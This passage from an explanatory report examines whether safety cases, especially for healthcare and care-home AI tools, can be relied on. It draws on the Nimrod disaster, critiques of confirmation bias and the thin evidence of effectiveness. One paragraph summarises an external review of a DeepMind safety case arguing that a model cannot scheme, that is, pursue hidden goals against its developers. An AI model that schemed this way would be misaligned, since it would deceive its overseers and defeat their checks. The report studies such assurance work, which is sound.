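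| DCB0160 version 3.2 (2018), under review | Health and adult social care organisations in England, which must have regard to it | Yes, in a clinical safety case report | The organisation's clinical safety officer | No |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002, as amended | Makers of medical devices | No; documented evidence against essential requirements | An approved body for higher classes; the maker for most Class I software | No general requirement |
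| ISO 14971 (2019) | Device makers that use it to support compliance | No; a risk management file | The maker, then any outside assessor | Estimates of probability where possible, but no confidence bound |
| AAMI/BSI 34971 (2023) | Makers of machine-learning devices, as guidance | No | The same people as for ISO 14971 | No general confidence bound |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 (2022) | Anyone who chooses or contracts to use it | Yes | Whoever the parties appoint | No |
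| BS 30440 (2023) | Suppliers of healthcare AI, voluntarily or by contract | No; evidence against listed criteria | The supplier or an independent auditor | No general confidence level |
| FDA infusion pump guidance (2014) | Pump makers applying to sell in the US | Recommended | The FDA | No general confidence level |
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices (January 2025) | Makers of AI devices applying to sell in the US | No | The FDA | Yes, confidence intervals |
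| FDA decision-support guidance (January 2026) | Makers deciding whether their software is a device | No | The maker at first; the FDA if it regulates the product | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, in force | Makers of devices sold in the EU | No; a justification for how the device meets each requirement | A notified body for class IIa and above | No general requirement |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and users of high-risk AI | No; technical documentation | A notified body for the devices covered; the provider for most other uses | Thresholds set in advance, but no confidence bound |

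## Whether safety cases can be relied on

England's standards can require an organisation to write a safety case, but they cannot guarantee that its argument is sound. Critics have warned for years that safety cases can reassure people without making anything safer. Their best-known example is a British military aircraft that exploded 18 months after its safety case was finished.

### The Nimrod safety case

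On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The official review, led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the review's finding that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The case failed even though it had an independent adviser. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer BAE Systems wrote the case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the defence company QinetiQ was the adviser.

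*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, describes the main failings of the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. The safety case left 40% of the risks without proper controls, including the one that destroyed a Nimrod. It did not address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel could reach pipes at 400 degrees, although the fleet had a history of fuel leaks. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

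Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long, obscure documents that gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether the consultants had followed the process, but not whether the argument was any good. A witness at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had similarly said that audits tended to "chase paper trails".

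Critics and supporters of safety cases draw opposite conclusions from the Nimrod accident. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, says that using safety cases contributed to it. Haddon-Cave agrees that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security, but he calls them "invaluable" when used properly. Hawkins quotes his review's judgement that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft. Nobody can test that judgement, but it is plausible because anyone who looked closely at the bay could have seen the hazard. The accident shows that a safety case can fail completely, but not how often that happens.

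Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but write them in-house, make them much shorter, give front-line staff a major role, and rename them "risk cases". According to Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement body, the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate defence aviation independently. The regulator kept the name "safety case", but its manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on the pitfalls. The Office for Nuclear Regulation also gives its inspectors a list of the Nimrod case's shortcomings.

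### Paperwork in the NHS

Clive Flashman, chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, thinks something similar has happened to England's clinical risk standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160. Flashman (2026), in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, defends them as the right instrument but says organisations have reduced them to paperwork to satisfy procurement. This is one person's opinion, though it fits the incentives. A supplier needs the documents to win a contract, and a buyer can record the requirement as met without anyone reading them.

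Flashman wants patients to have a place inside the framework, data on digital incidents to feed into the NHS's national system for learning from safety events, and clinical safety officers to have enough time, authority and protection to do their job. The first change would address the mistake of leaving people out, as happened with the Nimrod's crews. In the care home, the night carers know which residents never complain when they feel ill, and families may notice a change before it shows up in any reading. A consultant who works only from the maker's documents would not learn what the carers and families know.

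The third change matters because a clinical safety officer may have to tell an employer not to launch a product. An officer who fears for their job, or has one afternoon to review a 100-page document, is more likely to sign. Compliance also varies, so a buyer can't assume that every product in use has a safety case.

A weak case is often easy to recognise. Tim Kelly, who developed the six-step method for building GSN arguments, published a list of traps that Haddon-Cave repeats in his speech. One is to claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cite the hazard log. If the log contains only "carer to use professional judgement", the diagram looks complete even though nobody has made the argument about staff.

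### Arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance

In testimony on offshore drilling, which appears as the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence, seldom look for contrary evidence, and often ignore contrary evidence when they find it. They may also put effort into proving the system safe when they should be designing it to be safe. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, saying researchers have shown that producing a case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

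Part of the dispute is about what "safety case" means, and some supporters are defending a document that Leveson does not attack. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she limits the term to an argument for why a system is safe. In Squair's *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on an engineers' mailing list, Les Chambers defends a railway safety case that recorded what his team had planned, what it did and the evidence for it. Leveson replies that everyone writes a final report of that kind and that it needs no special name.

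A simple calculation shows how much damage the bias could do. Suppose that 70% of the tools a care company considers are acceptably safe. If authors can write a favourable safety case for 95% of the safe tools and 80% of the unsafe ones, then the chance that a tool with a favourable case is safe is

0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 73%.

A company learns almost nothing from an approved safety case if reviewers approve nearly every tool, safe or unsafe. If 70% of tools are safe, and tough reviewers approve 90% of the safe ones but only 30% of the unsafe ones, about 88% of approved tools will be safe. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but a company or regulator could start by counting how many of its safety cases led it to reject or redesign a product. If none did, it is probably not learning much from them.

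Peter Wilkinson, a supporter of safety cases who helped to build the British and Australian regimes for offshore oil, says in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that confirmation bias is exactly why those regimes depend on a regulator who rigorously challenges each case. This is a good answer for oil platforms, but England's health standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, do not require any outside body to approve a safety case. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists dependence on the culture of regulation among the published criticisms of the approach, and the English standards are a clear example.

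*Assurance 2.0* points out that outside reviewers do most of their work towards the end, when changes are expensive, and recommends recording defeaters from the start. It also describes a "countercase", a full argument that the top claim is false. For the care home, someone would argue that the alert tool makes residents less safe, citing the false alarms, the drop in bedside checks and the results for residents with dementia. If the countercase were nearly as convincing as the safety case, the company would have a good reason to wait.

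Hawkins accepts that confirmation bias and writing safety cases after the design is finished are both weaknesses. His method requires authors to stop after each level of the argument and look for reasons why it might be wrong before they write the next. He illustrates it with an insulin pump, treating the top claim as a proposal to investigate rather than assume. The method is sensible and inexpensive, but the example doesn't test whether it works. The people who wrote the argument would also be the ones looking for its flaws, unless the company appointed someone else.

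Reviewers of an AI safety case have tried Leveson's remedy of setting out to show that the system is unsafe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that an AI model is unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against its developers' wishes. The reviewers found that the purpose of the case was unclear, that its hazard assessment was limited, and that unresolved defeaters made it impossible to judge the remaining risk. They also noticed that the case claimed the model lacked certain abilities, while the evidence showed only what the model did in particular tasks.

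The reviewers judged a research document by the standard for a deployment decision, so some of the gaps are unsurprising. Still, their work supports both sides of the question of whether safety cases can be relied on. DeepMind had missed or left open serious problems, as Leveson would expect. But the reviewers could identify the gap between the tests and the claim because DeepMind had written both down.

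### The evidence on effectiveness

Nobody has shown that safety cases reduce accidents. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. Their admission is more credible because they are leading supporters of the method and work at the University of York, where much of it originated. They report that researchers have spent decades on notations, software and automation, and very little time finding out whether the method works.

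NASA funded the most thorough attempt to find out whether safety cases can be relied on. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described 12 uses of assurance cases in different fields and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. Their second report, from 2017, identified seven claims that supporters make, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and make responsibilities clearer. According to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, the second report relied entirely on interviews and on published literature, which contained little systematic research. Buhl and colleagues cite it as finding that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but practitioners are not the best judges of this because they have put so much work into their own safety cases.

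Graydon (2020), in *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, turned such claims into testable hypotheses. Each states that one form of argument benefits a particular person more, in some specific way, than an alternative does. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins find these useful but too narrow, because they leave out the type of system and the setting. They propose comparing a GSN safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the paperwork for the aviation software guidelines DO-178C. Researchers would measure how well engineers understood the hazards, then count software-related safety events over five years. One of their hypotheses is that a clearer argument makes little difference for a familiar braking system but reduces accidents for an aircraft that taxis by itself. If that is right, AI tools would benefit from clearer arguments more than most products would, but nobody has done the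 study.

Accident statistics do not settle the matter either. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support her claim. But the data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime started, so they cannot show what it changed. He also quotes a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases helped companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way. Opinions on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review was about perceived benefits, so it too depends largely on opinion.

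Care homes would be a much better place to run a trial than oil platforms, because deteriorations are common and there are thousands of homes. Researchers could randomly assign homes that use the same alert tool either to write a full safety case, with staff and an outside challenger, or to complete the usual hazard log. Detecting a fall in uncaught deteriorations from 40 to 25 per 1,000 would take about 2,200 deteriorations in each group if all were independent. With 20 deteriorations per home over a year and a modest correlation of 0.05 within each home, each group would need 2,200 × (1 + 19 × 0.05), or about 4,300 deteriorations, which would take about 215 homes. A trial of that size would be large but feasible, though a fall from 40 to 25 is a large improvement to hope for.

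### What reviewers overlook

A safety case is supposed to expose weak reasoning, but this helps only if readers notice the weakness. *A taxonomy of fallacies in system safety arguments* (William Greenwell and colleagues, 2006) draws partly on a survey of real safety arguments, so fallacies evidently get past the people who write and approve them. The taxonomy includes hasty generalisation and the omission of key evidence. In the care home, applying a miss rate from other homes without comparing the residents would be a hasty generalisation. Reporting the overall rate but not the four misses among 40 deteriorations in residents with dementia would omit key evidence.

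Omissions are the harder problem. Squair cites experiments on fault trees that began in the 1970s. In the best known, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed major branches, people hardly increased their estimate for "all other problems", and experienced mechanics made much the same mistake. Squair sees no reason why GSN diagrams would not mislead people in the same way. The experiments suggest that a neat diagram can make a short list of hazards look complete, although they did not involve safety cases. The first outline for the care home, which listed a single hazard, could have had this effect.

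Diagrams may add to the problem. Haddon-Cave has seen GSN charts yards long, and warns of "a false comfort in complexity". Kelly, who did more than almost anyone to promote the notation, also warns that coloured diagrams can make both authors and readers overconfident.

AI could help review safety cases, but it would probably help least with finding omissions. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes a method in which language models review assurance cases that researchers have converted from GSN into structured prose. The models apply four criteria from the GSN standard. Three mostly concern whether the argument is clear and well formed, and only the fourth concerns whether it is sufficient. A fluent argument about the wrong version of the software could do well on the first three. The AI graders that checked doctors' notes were much better at finding false statements than omissions, and a hazard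 missing from a safety case is a similar kind of omission.

A language model can draft a safety case in minutes, whether the tool is good or bad. The Nimrod safety case cost £400,000, so the aircraft's owners at least had to decide that it was worth paying for. In the earlier calculation, if favourable cases could be produced for 95% of unsafe tools as well as 95% of safe ones, the chance that a tool was safe would stay at 70% after a favourable case. Companies could instead use the same models to write countercases, which would cost just as little and be more useful.

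### Experience in healthcare

The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*, a 2012 review, describes safety cases as accepted best practice in Britain's safety-critical industries. Habli and colleagues quote the review's main argument that writing a safety case exposes hidden assumptions and makes it easier for others to question the evidence. This explains how a safety case should help but doesn't measure whether it does. In a later paper, Habli and colleagues concede that organisations adopt safety cases because they seem sensible, not because of conclusive evidence.

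Sujan and colleagues' 2016 review of safety cases in six UK industries was more cautious. They suggested that healthcare providers might do best to use safety cases to set out their risks, rather than to show regulators that care is acceptably safe. One reason was that healthcare had less experience of managing safety in advance, so a new regulatory demand could easily become a tick-box exercise, which is close to what Flashman says has happened.

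The best test of safety cases in hospitals came from the Health Foundation's Safer Clinical Systems programme, in which clinical teams wrote safety cases for the care they provided. In *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (2024), Elisa Liberati and colleagues analysed 13 of these cases and 143 interviews. Writing the cases helped teams find hazards, including some previously hidden. But it required skills and time that were in short supply, and front-line staff could not fix many of the problems they found, some of which even the hospital's board could not fix. Senior managers also had to choose between addressing hazards that might hurt someone and fixing problems that had already hurt people.

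This study is the most informative healthcare evidence because it shows what happens after a team finds a hazard. It had no comparison group and did not show that patients came to less harm. It also concerned clinical pathways in general. Developers can often correct a fault in their own software, as the engineers did with the sepsis model, but a care home with too few carers at night may be unable to fix the problem.

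### What critics would use instead

Leveson points to industries that became very safe without safety cases. Her main example is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme of strict requirements for submarines. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine every two or three years, and she says it has lost none since. In fact, USS *Scorpion* sank in 1968 with 99 people on board, though the Navy had not yet certified it under the programme. The record of certified submarines is still remarkable. Wilkinson objects that one organisation runs a small number of similar submarines, while oil platforms differ greatly in design and ownership. In this respect, care homes are more like oil platforms than submarines.

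Leveson also fears that companies want safety cases to avoid strict standards. She reports in the mailing-list thread that some of the American firms promoting them hoped to save time and money on hazard analysis. Tracy White, who works under a regulator that uses safety cases, replies that safety cases also cover compliance with standards. Lord Cullen recommended both fixed rules and safety cases for offshore oil, and Wilkinson says Britain and Australia have both. The two approaches can therefore be used together, although a company could still try to replace one with the other.

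Standards also lack the evidence that critics demand of safety cases. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, write that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software are effective, even though aviation software has a good record. Kelly (2011) adds that developers know more about their products than regulators do, so regulators may not foresee how a new product will fail.

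| Method | What it shows that a safety case alone does not | What a safety case adds |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive standard | Every maker has met the same minimum, which an inspector can check quickly | Why that minimum is enough for this tool and this home |
| Randomised trial | Whether residents come to less harm with the tool, including through effects nobody predicted | Which safeguards prevent rare harms, and what would make the result out of date |
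| Independent testing | The tool's error rate, from someone with no stake in the result | What error rate is acceptable, and what staff do about the errors |

Independent testing would do most to correct the weaknesses of current AI safety cases. For example, when the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model, the model performed much worse than the company had reported, and a persuasive argument could not have made up for that. But the test could not establish how many missed cases a hospital should accept, or whether its nurses would find them. A hospital still has to answer those questions, in a safety case or an equivalent document.

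Leveson's testimony also contains two ideas that would strengthen safety cases. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, American nuclear companies set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and linked its reviews to insurance. Insurers of care homes could similarly ask for an outside review of each AI tool's safety case. The second idea comes from aviation, where the regulator authorises expert engineers, some of whom work for the manufacturers, to approve technical data under its supervision. Clinical safety officers do a comparable job, but no regulator supervises their approvals. Supervision does not guarantee safety, however, and America's system of delegated approval drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

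### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer with limited time could start with these questions.

- **Did the people who use the tool help to write the case?** Very few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod knew that its safety case existed. A night carer should be able to recognise their own shift in the description.
- **Which serious hazards are still open, and who accepted them?** The Nimrod's authors left 40% of risks without proper controls. A reviewer should read the log itself, not a sentence saying that somebody has dealt with everything in it.
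- **What result would have stopped the project?** The Nimrod's owners assumed it was safe anyway. A company that cannot name such a result has probably made the same assumption about its tool.
- **Who tried to show that the tool is unsafe, and what changed as a result?** The answer should name someone who did not write the case and will not profit from the sale.
- **What is missing from the list of hazards?** People overlook absent branches in a diagram. It helps to write a separate list before reading the authors' own, then compare the two.
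- **Does each piece of evidence support the exact claim above it?** DeepMind's reviewers found tests of behaviour beneath a claim about abilities. In a care home, training certificates often appear beneath a claim that staff catch errors.
- **Can the organisation fix what it finds?** Hospital teams discovered hazards that they had no power to remove. Each action needs an owner with the money and authority to carry it out.
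- **When did someone last use the case to make a decision?** If nobody has opened it since the contract was signed, it was probably written for procurement.
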